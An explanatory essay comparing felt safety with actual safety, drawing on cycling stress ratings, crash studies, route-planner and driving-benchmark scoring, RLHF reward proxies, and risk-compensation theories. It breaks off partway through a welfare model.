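# Whether AI systems should optimize for people feeling safe or being safe

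## Feeling safe, being safe, and what a system is told to aim for

People are safe when serious harm is unlikely, and they feel safe when nothing around them seems threatening. The two usually go together, but when they don't, anyone who builds a machine that makes choices for other people has to decide which one it should pursue. A route planner, for example, has to choose between a quiet detour and a busy main road. A chatbot answering a question about chest pain can calm the person asking or tell them to go to hospital.

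*The Psychology of Security (Part 1)* (Schneier, 2008) is about burglary and terrorism, but its distinction between the reality and the feeling of security applies well to AI systems. Schneier, a security technologist, treats the reality as mathematical. It depends on how probable various harms are and how well the countermeasures work, and an insurance company with enough data can calculate it. The feeling is a psychological reaction to those same risks and countermeasures, and it can differ from the reality. For example, two neighbours with identical locks may have quite different fears of burglary.

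### The basic terms

Actual risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, for one trip, one task or one use of a system. Being safe means that this risk is low, not zero. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers call a system safe when its risk is acceptable. Somebody has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Somebody also has to put severities on a common scale, because there is no natural way to compare a one-in-a-thousand chance of a broken wrist with a one-in-a-million chance of death.

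Exposure is the amount of an activity that takes place, such as miles ridden or questions asked, and a count of injuries means little without it. Schneier contrasts the 40,000 people killed by cars each year in the United States with the hundreds killed by aircraft worldwide. Those figures, from 2008, are totals, and Americans drive far more than they fly. Flying is still much safer per mile, but in other cases accounting for exposure changes the answer. *Exploring factors influencing the strength of the safety-in-numbers effect* (Elvik, 2017) describes one such case, in which accidents between cyclists and motor vehicles rise less than in proportion to the number of people cycling. Suppose cycling doubles in a town and these accidents go up by 40%. More cyclists are injured, but each ride carries 30% less risk.

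Felt safety is how safe people judge or feel themselves to be. Researchers mostly measure it by asking people. In studies of automated cars, passengers fill in questionnaires, move a slider during the ride, or press harder with a finger as the situation gets more alarming, according to *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025). These methods are all subjective and open to bias. Other researchers record heart rate or eye movements, and transport planners sometimes rate streets instead of asking people, as with the four-step Level of Traffic Stress for cyclists. A place has no single level of felt safety, because people disagree. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues collected 3,669 ratings of street photographs in the English town of Huddersfield for *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026). Two people looking at the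 same photograph differed by an average of 1.17 points on a five-point scale.

People easily confuse trust with reliance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that a machine or another person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or acting on a system's advice. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since an operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it. People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

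A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of the thing that matters. Felt safety can serve as a proxy for actual safety, for instance when a designer has plenty of ratings of how safe people feel but few injury records. A designer can also value felt safety for its own sake. The designer needs to know which is the case, because if felt safety stops tracking injuries, it is only worth optimizing if it was a goal in itself.

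### Four combinations

Actual risk can be low or high, and people can feel safe or not, so there are four cases.

| | Feels safe | Feels dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Low actual risk** | Riding in an office lift | Flying on a commercial airliner |
| **High actual risk** | Driving home exhausted on a familiar road | Crossing a fast, unlit road on foot |

According to Schneier, these mismatches arise because people exaggerate risks that are spectacular, rare, new or beyond their control, and play down those that are common, familiar and voluntary. An airline passenger in an unfamiliar machine that someone else is steering may therefore feel less safe than an exhausted driver at the wheel on a familiar road. Machines can add other mismatches. Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* that a driverless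 car may alarm its passenger even when it is driving safely, if the manoeuvre is unusual and the car doesn't clearly signal what it is about to do.

Experience corrects some of these errors. *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (Schneier, 2008) argues that feeling and reality converge when people see enough good and bad outcomes to draw a conclusion and emotion doesn't distort their judgment. People can tell from crime figures that a burglar alarm is useless, but they may not notice that a defence against terrorism is useless, since there were hardly any attacks before it either. Serious crashes are also rare for any one cyclist or driver, so people learn slowly from personal experience on the road too.

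In *Subjective and Objective Safety*, Sørensen and Mosslemi (2009) give a rough estimate of how often feeling safe and being safe conflict on the roads. They assessed 125 variants of road-safety measures that may affect vulnerable road users, and judged that 78 improve both kinds of safety and 25 improve one but worsen the other. These judgments are largely theoretical, because earlier researchers had directly studied the effect on felt safety for only 14 of the 54 broader measures under review. But if the estimate is roughly right, a designer who follows people's feelings will usually do well and will go wrong in about one case in five.

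### Where the aim gets set

A route planner's aim is defined by its cost function, a formula that assigns a number to every stretch of street. The planner returns the route with the lowest total. OpenTripPlanner's *OSM tag mapping*, part of the documentation for a journey-planning program, lists the "safety" multipliers for cyclists: 0.6 for a cycleway, 0.98 for a residential street and 2.06 for a primary road. If nothing else counts, the planner will therefore route a cyclist along up to 2.1 kilometres of residential street or 3.4 kilometres of cycleway to avoid one kilometre of primary road.

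These multipliers depend on the slope of the street and its labels in OpenStreetMap, a collaborative online map, according to OpenTripPlanner's *Troubleshooting Routing*. Sand gets a score of 100, presumably because it is so bad to cycle on, not because a sandy track is a hundred times deadlier than a paved one. So "safety" in this software combines danger, effort and comfort, and the calculation for a street doesn't include its number of crashes.

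Parkinson and colleagues are more explicit about what their walking planner measures. An AI model describes street photographs in words, a classifier sorts the descriptions by how threatening the place seems, and the planner multiplies each street's length by a factor between one and three. On walks of 3 to 6 kilometres in Manchester, a median detour of 2.73% gave 12.78% more length on "low-risk" streets. Low risk here means that a street looks unthreatening, and the team tells users that the scores do not predict crime. The scores are also a weak guide to how people feel, correlating at only 0.26 with the Huddersfield ratings. Most other planners that consider safety use crime or crash records, so they count a street as safe if nobody has reported an offence there, whatever it is like to walk down.

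Driving systems usually face several demands at once. NAVSIM, a benchmark on which researchers test them, grades a planned path in its first version with a formula that *PlanWAM* (2026) sets out:

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,C}{12}$$

NC drops when the car causes a collision, and DAC drops when it leaves the drivable area. TTC checks for imminent collisions, and EP measures progress along the route. C checks that acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within comfortable bounds. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that a zero in a multiplied term makes the whole score zero, while the added terms allow compromise. A path that is perfect apart from a very rough ride scores 10/12, the same as a comfortable path with only 60% of the possible progress. No amount of comfort can make up for a zero in NC. C is itself a proxy,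 since it describes the car's motion and not anybody's feelings.

With a chatbot, much of the aim comes from human ratings, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how it works. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. Then they show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. From many such choices they fit a reward model, a second program that gives any answer a score *r*. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

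$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean that a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a one-point gap means about a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring one. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version. The reward model is a proxy for how good an answer is, because a rater who compares two answers about chest pain reads the text without seeing what happens to the patient.

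Developers now also use ratings from other AI systems and, in fields such as mathematics and coding, automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. These checks only work when a program can verify the answer, which rules out much advice about danger. Companies also choose what to track after release. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that it pays attention to whether they come back. Users may come back because advice protected them or because it soothed them, and a count of return visits doesn't distinguish between the two.

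### From hazard to harm

Harm depends on both the hazard and how people behave, and an AI system affects both, whatever its aim. It changes the hazard, for instance by routing a cyclist away from lorries. It also gives signals, such as a green line on a map or a confident tone, that change how safe people feel and therefore what they do.

A designer can change the signals that make people feel safe without making them safer. Schneier observes that one can make people feel more secure by making them more secure and hoping they notice, or by changing only the feeling and hoping they don't notice. Either way, the feeling affects what people do. *Pedestrians’ and cyclists’ behaviours are greatly affected by their feelings*, from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, reports that perceived risk and worry together determine which forms of transport pedestrians and cyclists choose. Parkinson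 and colleagues note that fear of crime leads people to change their routes or give up journeys.

This is why "safer with behaviour held fixed" and "safer after people respond" are different claims. Write *E* for exposure, *h* for the hazard and *b* for how people behave. Then

$$\text{total harm} = E \times r(h, b)$$

where *r* is the risk per mile. An engineering estimate typically changes *h* and leaves *E* and *b* alone. Suppose it shows a 30% fall in risk per mile. If people then travel 20% more miles, just as carefully as before, total harm falls by only 16% (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84), though every mile is still 30% safer. If they travel the same distance with less care, and the lower risk per mile rises by 20% as a result, total harm also falls by 16%, but now each mile is only 16% safer. Had carelessness raised it by 50%, the system would have left everyone slightly worse off than before.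 Researchers call this loss of care risk compensation, and its best-known case is the Peltzman effect; how large it is in practice is a matter of long dispute.

People's responses can also reduce risk. If Elvik's safety-in-numbers effect is causal, a route planner that gets nervous cyclists onto the road lowers the risk for those already there. Parkinson and colleagues raise the opposite possibility for walkers. When a popular planner steers people away from a street, fewer passers-by are there to notice trouble, and the street may become more dangerous for those who still use it.

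Tests differ in how much the surrounding traffic reacts to the tested car. In NAVSIM's first version, according to *MORE* (2026), the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. *FPD-Drive* (2026) reports that the second version adds a stage in which the traffic responds to the car. This is an improvement, but reacting to one manoeuvre is very different from learning over months that driverless cars always give way.

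An AI system can perform much worse when people use it than when it is tested alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots, all now well out of date, on ten medical scenarios. Alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some of the accuracy was lost because users left out symptoms, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. More was lost when users failed to include the correct suggestions in their own answers. Ordinary human behaviour undid most of the measured accuracy, without anyone taking extra risks because they felt protected.

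### Three possible aims

A designer could aim for people to feel safe. Fear restricts people's lives whether or not it is well founded, and Parkinson and colleagues consider perceived safety useful to measure in its own right. A designer could instead aim for people to be safe, as engineers traditionally have, and consider feelings only where they change behaviour and so change the harm. A third option is to aim for actual safety and treat felt safety as a separate goal or a constraint. Fearnley and colleagues argue for something close to this third option. They want safety assessments of AI to count psychological harm in itself, not only when it leads to physical harm.

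The choice of aim can change what a system does. Suppose a planner has two routes to offer a cyclist. The canal path carries a risk of three injuries per million trips, and riders rate it 4.6 out of 5 for felt safety. The street route carries a risk of two per million and a rating of 3.8. A planner that aims for felt safety returns the canal path, and one that aims for actual safety returns the street route. Under the mixed aim, the result depends on whether the designer treats felt safety as a goal or a constraint. As a goal, it is weighted in the planner's score, like comfort in the driving score, and a large enough weight makes the planner return the canal path. As a constraint, it sets a minimum rating, and the planner returns the safest route that meets it. That is the street route if the minimum is 3.5, but the canal path if the minimum is 4, despite its higher injury risk.

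## Traffic stress: how well a measure of comfort predicts crashes

Planners have designed cycle networks around felt safety for more than a decade, and many of them use the same rating scheme. That makes cycling a good case for checking whether few people get hurt on the streets that feel comfortable.

Mekuria, Furth and Nixon (2012) proposed the Level of Traffic Stress (LTS) scheme in *Low-Stress Bicycling and Network Connectivity*, a report for the Mineta Transportation Institute. They use "traffic stress" to mean perceived danger together with the noise, fumes and other unpleasantness of riding close to cars. Official cycle maps showed where a city had painted lanes or put up signs, and some of those lanes ran beside 40 mph traffic. Mekuria and colleagues wanted a map of the streets people would be willing to use.

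Most of the level of traffic stress (LTS) categories come from Roger Geller, the bicycle coordinator of Portland, Oregon, who had sorted residents by how much traffic they would tolerate. LTS 1 should be tolerable for most children and LTS 2 for most adults. LTS 3 suits the people Geller called "enthused and confident", who will ride on a busier road if they have a lane to themselves. Only the "strong and fearless" tolerate LTS 4, and Geller estimated that they make up under 1% of the population. The criteria for LTS 2 follow Dutch design standards because 80% of Dutch people cycle at least once a week, including many women and older people. That is good evidence that people will ride on such streets, but it doesn't show how often they are injured there.

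### Rating a street

The rating depends mainly on how well cyclists are separated from cars, how many lanes the road has and how fast the traffic moves. A path with a kerb or a row of posts between bikes and cars gets LTS 1. A painted lane can get anything from 1 to 4, depending on its width, the speed limit, the number of car lanes and how often vehicles block it. Where cyclists share the road with cars, the score depends on speed and the number of lanes, with a small allowance for residential streets. Junctions have criteria of their own. These are the LTS scores for crossing a road that has neither traffic lights nor an island in the middle:

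| Road being crossed | Limit up to 30 mph | Limit of 35 mph | Limit of 40 mph or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lanes at most | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Four or five lanes | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Six lanes or more | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A street or a whole route gets the score of its worst element. Mekuria and colleagues reason that people who refuse to ride on an LTS 4 street won't take a route that includes one, even if the streets on either side are pleasant.

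A residential street with two lanes, a 30 mph limit and no bike lane starts at LTS 2, because shared streets of that width and speed get LTS 2 or 3 and residential ones get the lower value. If the street meets a five-lane, 40 mph road without traffic lights at the end of the block, the whole block takes the crossing's score of LTS 4. The score has to go on the block because route-finding software would otherwise connect the quiet streets on either side of the big road and ignore the crossing. Traffic lights would bring the block back down to LTS 2, since the scheme doesn't count crossings with lights as barriers.

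Lowering the limit on the big road to 30 mph would also bring the block back to LTS 2, even with five lanes and no traffic lights. Dutch guidelines don't allow crossings of more than two lanes without lights. Mekuria and colleagues admit that such a crossing "may be unpleasant and unsafe (statistically speaking)", but give it LTS 2 because most American adults will still cross there. The rating in this case is based on what people will put up with rather than their risk of injury.

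In San José, 64% of the network was rated LTS 1, but stressful roads separated the quiet streets from one another. Cyclists could therefore make only 4.7% of commutes of up to six miles without going above LTS 2 or adding more than 25% to the distance (or more than a third of a mile on short trips).

Other agencies have since changed the criteria. The City of Madison's *Current MPO LTS Methodology*, for example, has included motor traffic volume since 2023, and it rates protected bike lanes LTS 2, while the original rated them LTS 1.

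### Whether the levels match cyclists' opinions

The levels rest on assumptions about what people find stressful. Harvey, Fang and Rodriguez (2019), in *Evaluating Alternative Measures of Bicycling Level of Traffic Stress*, compared seven versions of LTS with cyclists' ratings of their rides in Portland and in Austin, Texas. The cyclists had used an app called Ride Report to give each ride a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and a street's score was the share of positive ratings. Streets with lower stress tended to have higher scores, but the relationship was weak. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the rank correlation averaged 0.26 in Portland and 0.13 in Austin. Streets one stress level lower had scores only 2% to 3% higher. Most streets had similar scores, though, so even this small gain would lift a middling street above roughly two-thirds of the others.

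Part of the weakness probably comes from the ratings. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down covers a whole ride, so one frightening junction can lower the rating of every street on the route. People who find a street too stressful avoid it, so they never rate it. The match was better among cyclists who rode slowly and made short trips, whom the team took to be less experienced. LTS was mainly designed for less experienced riders.

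The seven versions also differed in how they rated the same streets. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they averaged 0.54 in Portland and 0.59 in Austin. A finding about "LTS 3 streets" in one city may therefore not apply in a city that uses a different version.

### Stress and crashes

Stressful streets have more cyclist crashes, and more severe ones. *Cyclist-Involved Crashes and Level of Traffic Stress* (2025) covers seven years of crashes from every metropolitan planning area in Arizona. It models the number of cyclist crashes on each stretch of street and, separately, how badly the cyclist was hurt in each crash. Crash frequency and injury severity were both higher where traffic stress was higher. Harvey and colleagues describe an earlier study of ten years of crashes in four New Hampshire cities, where level of traffic stress also predicted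 severity.

One reason is that speed and separation from motor traffic, two of the main inputs to LTS, affect crashes directly. *How does hourly variation in exposure to cyclists and motorised vehicles …*, a Dutch study, reports that extra motor traffic adds more bicycle crashes on 50 km/h roads than on 30 km/h roads. Extra traffic also adds more crashes where cyclists have a painted lane or no lane than where they have a separate path.

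The severity result from Arizona is easier to interpret because it compares crashes with other crashes, so the number of people cycling on each road matters much less. Crash counts depend heavily on that number. If fear keeps most cyclists off a road, its crash count will be low even if the road is dangerous.

Raw injury counts can mislead when streets carry different numbers of trips. Suppose a quiet street has four injuries in a million bicycle trips a year, while a main road has one in 50,000. The quiet street has four times as many injuries, but the main road is five times as dangerous per trip, with 20 injuries per million trips against 4. If the main road happened to have no injuries one year, that would be little evidence that it was safe. When nobody is hurt in *n* trips, the true injury rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. For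 50,000 trips, that is 60 per million, fifteen times the rate on the quiet street.

*A Street-Specific Analysis of Level of Traffic Stress Trends* (Imrit, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 10% of Toronto's roads and paths carry 75% of its cycling. The data come from Strava, a fitness app whose users tend to be keen and experienced, so the pattern may be different for nervous cyclists.

Von Stülpnagel, Petinaud and Lißner (2022), in *Crash risk and subjective risk perception during urban cycling*, compared different kinds of street by their crashes and by the reports of danger that the public had submitted to a crowdsourcing project. In the raw counts, cycle lanes and tracks seemed to do little good. Once the researchers corrected for the number of cyclists, streets with lanes or tracks were safer than streets without, and felt safer too. The raw counts of reports were as misleading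 as the raw counts of crashes, because a popular street has more people on it to report danger.

Even an injury rate per trip may understate the danger to a beginner whom a route planner sends down a frightening road. The cyclists who still use that road are presumably the confident ones, and they may also be more skilled.

In *Exploring the relationship between cyclists' perceived unsafety, crash risk, and exposure*, Uijtdewilligen, Ulak and colleagues (2025) estimated two probabilities for each section of road in the Dutch cities of Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht: that a cyclist would call it unsafe, and that a bicycle crash would happen there. Here too, the two were positively correlated, but perceived unsafety rose faster than crash risk as the number of cyclists grew. Crash risk stayed fairly low at first, possibly because of the safety-in-numbers effect that Elvik described,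 then climbed more steeply once cycling passed a certain volume. With more motor traffic, both rose more gradually.

A planner that followed people's feelings in these cities would therefore steer them away from crowded cycle routes more than the crashes justify. It would still usually identify the more dangerous of two roads.

### Dangers that cyclists overlook

Von Stülpnagel and colleagues found that cyclists seem to underestimate the risk on cycleways that run against the direction of the cars, and on 30 km/h streets where they meet a faster road. The second case is much like the side street in the LTS example, because the street feels calm until the junction. LTS may do better than cyclists' own impressions at such junctions, because a bad crossing raises the score of the whole block.

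LTS does not help predict falls. In *The perception of bicycle crashes with and without motor vehicles*, Schepers, de Geus and colleagues (2020) asked 1,931 middle-aged and older cyclists in the Netherlands and Belgium which type of crash puts the most cyclists in hospital. Sixty per cent chose crashes with a motor vehicle, but about 83% of seriously injured cyclists in both countries were hurt without one being involved, mostly by falling or hitting an obstacle such as a kerb. The mistake was least common in the Netherlands. Schepers and colleagues suggest this is because Dutch cycle paths keep people away from fast traffic, so they have less reason to worry about it.

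Cyclists have reason to fear cars. Crashes with motor vehicles account for slightly more than half of cyclists' deaths in the Netherlands, and a rider can do little about a lorry coming up from behind. But a measure based on that fear will miss much of what puts cyclists in hospital. The City of Madison lists steep hills, poor pavement and rough or skewed railway crossings among the factors its LTS method leaves out, and all of these can make a cyclist fall on an empty street.

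Felt safety can also change from one second to the next. In *When Feeling Safe Becomes Risky*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) put 72 people on a virtual-reality bicycle simulator, on a street modelled on the old city of Suzhou in China. They recorded the riders' brain activity, using the strength of the alpha rhythm as a sign of feeling safe. They also calculated how soon a vehicle would hit the bicycle if both kept the same course and speed. After a car overtook them, riders relaxed even though the vehicles behind it were still a threat. This mismatch between felt and actual safety was larger where the street was enclosed and had dense greenery. The study didn't observe real crashes, and brain rhythms measure fear only indirectly, so this is weaker evidence than the crash studies. It still suggests that pleasant-looking streets can feel safer than they are, which is a concern when a computer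 rates streets from photographs, because it can judge only their appearance.

### Models that rate streets from photographs

Many cities lack the data on speeds, parking and lanes that an LTS rating needs, so researchers have trained AI models to rate streets from pictures. What the models learn depends on the labels on the training pictures.

Lin, Saxe and Chan (2023), in *AutoLTS*, used 39,153 street-view images from Toronto and calculated each street's LTS label from city data. Their model identified the exact level from the image alone for 62% to 73% of streets, depending on the part of the city tested. It separated low stress (LTS 1 and 2) from high stress (LTS 3 and 4) with about 94% accuracy, but labeling every street low-stress would have been about 84% accurate, because about 84% of the streets were low-stress. Adding the speed limit and the number of lanes raised accuracy on the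 exact level to between 89% and 95%.

Even a perfect version of this model would only reproduce the criteria behind its labels, and the Toronto criteria don't include crossings. If it carried little traffic, the residential street in the earlier example would keep its LTS 2 rating right up to the 40 mph road. Lin and colleagues warn that underestimating stress may be worse for route planning than overestimating it, because a planner that underestimates stress could send people onto roads they can't cope with.

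Newer models learn directly from people's opinions. For *Persona-aware and Explainable Bikeability Assessment*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 12,400 assessments of streets in Washington, D.C., from 427 cyclists, who rated how safe and comfortable each street looked and whether they would ride there. The team also used an image generator to add bike lanes or change their width, so people could judge the same street with and without them. The model predicts separate ratings for Geller's four types of cyclist. *Which cycling environment appears safer?* (2024) uses simpler data, consisting of 7,281 comparisons in which people picked which of two photographs looked safer for cycling, with ties allowed.

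Parkinson and colleagues built a walking planner that learned from only 49 photographs, which people had rated for fear of crime. Its correlation with the Huddersfield ratings was 0.26. People disagree so much that no model could be expected to get above about 0.74, so the planner reached roughly a third of what is possible. A later version did 44% better on the standard test data but no better in Huddersfield, where its correlation was 0.25. A higher benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that a planner has got better at predicting how people feel in a real town.

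Photographs also go out of date. *Assessing the Feasibility of a Video-Based Conversational Chatbot Survey* (2026) describes a New York pilot in which people gave their views on videos of nine street segments. Protected bike lanes, which should feel safe, drew many "unsafe" judgments where there was construction. A planner relying on last year's photograph of the street would miss the construction.

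None of these models was trained on injury data. Dai and colleagues defend this by arguing, reasonably, that people can often spot a hazard before anyone has crashed there. Crashes are also rarer than ratings, so a model trained only on crashes would have little data for most streets. But if people overlook a danger, as they do with falls and with quiet streets that meet fast ones, a model that predicts their opinions perfectly will fail to detect it too.

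### Choosing a route by stress and by injuries

A planner that goes by stress and one that goes by injuries add up a route differently. If *s* is the stress level of each element, *r* the injury rate per kilometre on each street, *L* the street's length and *c* the injury risk at each crossing, then

$$\text{stress} = \max_i s_i \qquad\qquad \text{expected injuries} = \sum_i r_i L_i + \sum_j c_j$$

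Stress is the worst value anywhere on the route, and its length doesn't matter. Injuries accumulate with every kilometre and every crossing.

Suppose a planner can send a cyclist along back streets that cross a five-lane, 40 mph road without traffic lights, or along a painted bike lane on a 35 mph road with traffic lights at every major junction. These figures are invented.

| | Back streets | Bike lane |
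|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 km | 6 km |
| Worst element | The crossing (LTS 4) | The 35 mph road (LTS 3) |
| Injuries per million km | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Injuries per million uses of the crossing | 1 | None to cross |
| Expected injuries per million trips | 5 × 0.4 + 1 = 3 | 6 × 1.0 = 6 |

A planner that minimizes stress chooses the bike lane, because LTS 3 is better than LTS 4, while one that minimizes injuries chooses the back streets, which have half the injury risk. They differ because the stress rating gives one frightening crossing more weight than five kilometres of safer riding. Both methods would choose the bike lane if the crossing were more dangerous than assumed, with more than 4 injuries per million crossings.

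Crash records can rarely show which side of that line a crossing is on. If 100 cyclists a day use it, a rate of 1 per million means one injury every 27 years, and a rate of 4 per million means one every seven years. A city would have to use a figure from similar crossings elsewhere or rely on something like a stress rating.

Detours can also make the two methods favour different routes. Suppose 17 of every 100 serious injuries on a direct route involve a motor vehicle, as in the Dutch and Belgian figures, and a car-free path removes all of those without changing the risk of other serious injuries per kilometre. If the path is 25% longer, the 100 serious injuries become 83 × 1.25, or about 104. The more relaxing route would lead to slightly more serious injuries but probably fewer deaths, since most deaths involve cars. If the direct route were a fast main road, where cars presumably cause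 far more than 17% of the serious injuries, the path could easily reduce both.

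## Risk compensation: how a safer system can change what people choose to do

The route comparisons above assume that cyclists take the same care on every street. But people who feel protected may become less careful, and so lose some of that protection. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, traces the idea to 1938, when Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer. They reasoned that a driver soon learns how quickly the car can stop and goes back to leaving the same relative margin.

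Later theories differ on why people respond like this, and therefore on how much of the protection remains. Under some of them, people can end up in more danger than before.

### Protection makes risky driving cheaper

The best-known theory comes from the economist Sam Peltzman. In the 1960s the US government began to require safety devices such as seat belts in new cars, and engineers estimated how many lives these would save. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman argued that such estimates may be too high because they leave out how drivers respond to the devices.

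In Peltzman's model, drivers want to stay alive, but they also want "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and general recklessness. More intensity raises their chance of dying. A seat belt makes that increase smaller, because a crash at any given speed is less likely to kill the driver. Drivers therefore tend to choose more intensity, just as people usually buy more of a product when its price falls.

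Suppose a driver would pay $4 to eliminate the risk of dying on a trip at their usual speed, and $7 to eliminate it at a higher speed that saves $2 worth of time. Speeding up adds $3 of risk to save $2 of time, so the driver doesn't do it. An airbag that halves the chance of dying in any crash reduces the risk to $2 at the usual speed and $3.50 at the higher one. Speeding up now adds only $1.50 of risk, so the driver speeds up. The risk therefore falls from $4 to $3.50, or 12.5%, instead of the 50% an engineer would predict by assuming no change in speed.

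This is a sensible choice for the driver, who arrives sooner and is still safer than before. Pedestrians are worse off because airbags don't protect them from the extra crashes. If the higher speed is riskier only because it makes crashes more likely, crashes are now 75% more frequent (7/4 = 1.75).

Peltzman's theory gives the direction of the response but not its size, which depends on what drivers want. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) describes a "demand for risk" that depends on drivers' desire to earn more and on how much they expect to lose in a crash. A driver with no use for extra speed would keep the whole benefit of the airbag. Peltzman estimated that drivers had offset the entire safety benefit of the regulations, which other researchers dispute, but his theory is just as compatible with drivers offsetting only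 a small part of it.

People can also compensate without driving faster. Vrolix reports that the economist Orr broadened the definition of driving intensity to include letting teenagers drive, setting out in bad weather and driving while tired or drunk. A study that measured only speed would miss these.

### A target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim, called risk homeostasis. He thought that people constantly compare the risk they feel with the risk they are willing to accept, and act to close the gap, much as a thermostat does with temperature. Drivers speed up or pay less attention when they feel less risk than they will accept, and take more care when they feel more. The driver with the airbag would therefore keep speeding up past $3.50 of risk until it was back to $4.

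If Wilde is right, better cars and roads make people safer only until they adjust their behavior. A country's long-run accident rate would then depend on how much risk its people will tolerate, and governments could lower the rate only by reducing that tolerance. Wilde suggested rewarding drivers who haven't crashed and punishing those who have.

Supporters often point to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply immediately afterward, but accident rates returned to their old level within a year. This fits Wilde's theory, since the roads felt more dangerous until people got used to them, but it fits Peltzman's equally well. If driving at a given speed becomes riskier, people choose to drive more slowly, and they speed up again as the unfamiliarity wears off and the risk falls.

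Critics object that Wilde never explained in detail how people set their target or how to measure it. Without a separate measure of the target, a supporter can explain any lasting fall in deaths by saying that the target must have fallen too. Wilde also stated the theory for whole populations, and it is hard to apply to one person's decisions. In 1949, well before Wilde, Smeed accepted that drivers tend to offset the safety benefit of better roads, but he saw no reason why the number of accidents should always stay exactly the same.

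In both theories, people respond to the risk they perceive, which may not be the risk they face. Klebelsberg made this gap the centre of a third theory, which Vrolix also describes. According to this theory, traffic becomes safer when actual safety improves more than felt safety, and more dangerous when the reverse happens. For example, clearing the view at a junction reduces the danger at any given speed. But if drivers' sense of safety improves much more than their actual safety, they may speed up enough to cause more accidents than before.

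### The feedback factor

Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, proposed a way to record how people respond without assuming any particular cause. Engineers estimate how much a measure would improve safety if nobody changed their behaviour. The actual improvement is that estimate multiplied by a correction:

$$\Delta S_{\text{actual}} = (1 + f) \times \Delta S_{\text{engineering}}$$

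The number *f* is the feedback factor. If a country has 1,000 road deaths a year and engineers expect a measure to cut them by 20%, the outcomes look like this:

| *f* | Change in deaths | Deaths per year | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% fewer | 800 | Behaviour makes no difference |
| −0.5 | 10% fewer | 900 | People use up half the benefit |
| −1 | None | 1,000 | People use up all of it |
| −1.5 | 10% more | 1,100 | The measure backfires |

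The driver with the airbag has an *f* of −0.75, because a 50% improvement shrank to 12.5%. Wilde's theory implies that *f* settles at −1 for any measure that doesn't change people's target level of risk. The factor can also be positive, for example when a measure reminds people of danger and they take more care. An *f* of 0.2 would turn the expected 20% cut into a 24% cut.

Evans expected *f* to be very close to zero for measures that most road users don't know about, such as protective beams hidden inside car doors. The formula also covers changes that engineers expect to do harm. If they expect 20% more deaths and *f* is −1.5, deaths fall by 10%, the kind of surprise Sweden had in 1967.

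Evans avoided the term "risk compensation" because it implies a reason for the change in behaviour. Different changes in behaviour can produce the same *f*. In an earlier example, a 30% cut in risk per mile shrank to a 16% cut in total harm, which gives an *f* of about −0.47 whether people travelled more or took less care.

The formula can't describe a change that only affects feelings. Suppose an app starts colouring its recommended streets green but sends cyclists down the same streets as before. The engineering effect is zero, so the formula gives zero whatever *f* is, even if cyclists see the green and stop looking over their shoulders. Painted pedestrian crossings are similar. Evans suggests that they gave pedestrians a sense of security without making drivers more careful, and lists them among the measures that backfired.

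### When a worse environment leaves people better off

Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010), in *Beneficial safety decreases*, built a model in which making an environment more dangerous can help the people in it. A person chooses how much risk to take. The chance of harm is *p*, and taking more risk also raises the chance of some benefit, such as getting home early. In their worked example, that chance is

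$$q = \alpha\sqrt{p}$$

where a higher *α* means a better environment or a more skilful person. Because of the square root, the first bit of risk brings a lot of benefit and each further bit brings less. Driving at 20 km/h instead of 5 gets a person home much sooner for little extra danger, but going from 100 to 115 doesn't.

The person's welfare is the chance of the benefit minus the chance of harm, with harm weighted by a number *k* that reflects how much the person minds it:

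$$u(p) = \alpha\sqrt{p} - kp$$

Welfare is highest where a little more risk would add as much benefit as harm, so the slope of this curve is zero:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2\sqrt{p}} = k \quad\Rightarrow\quad p^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4k^2}$$

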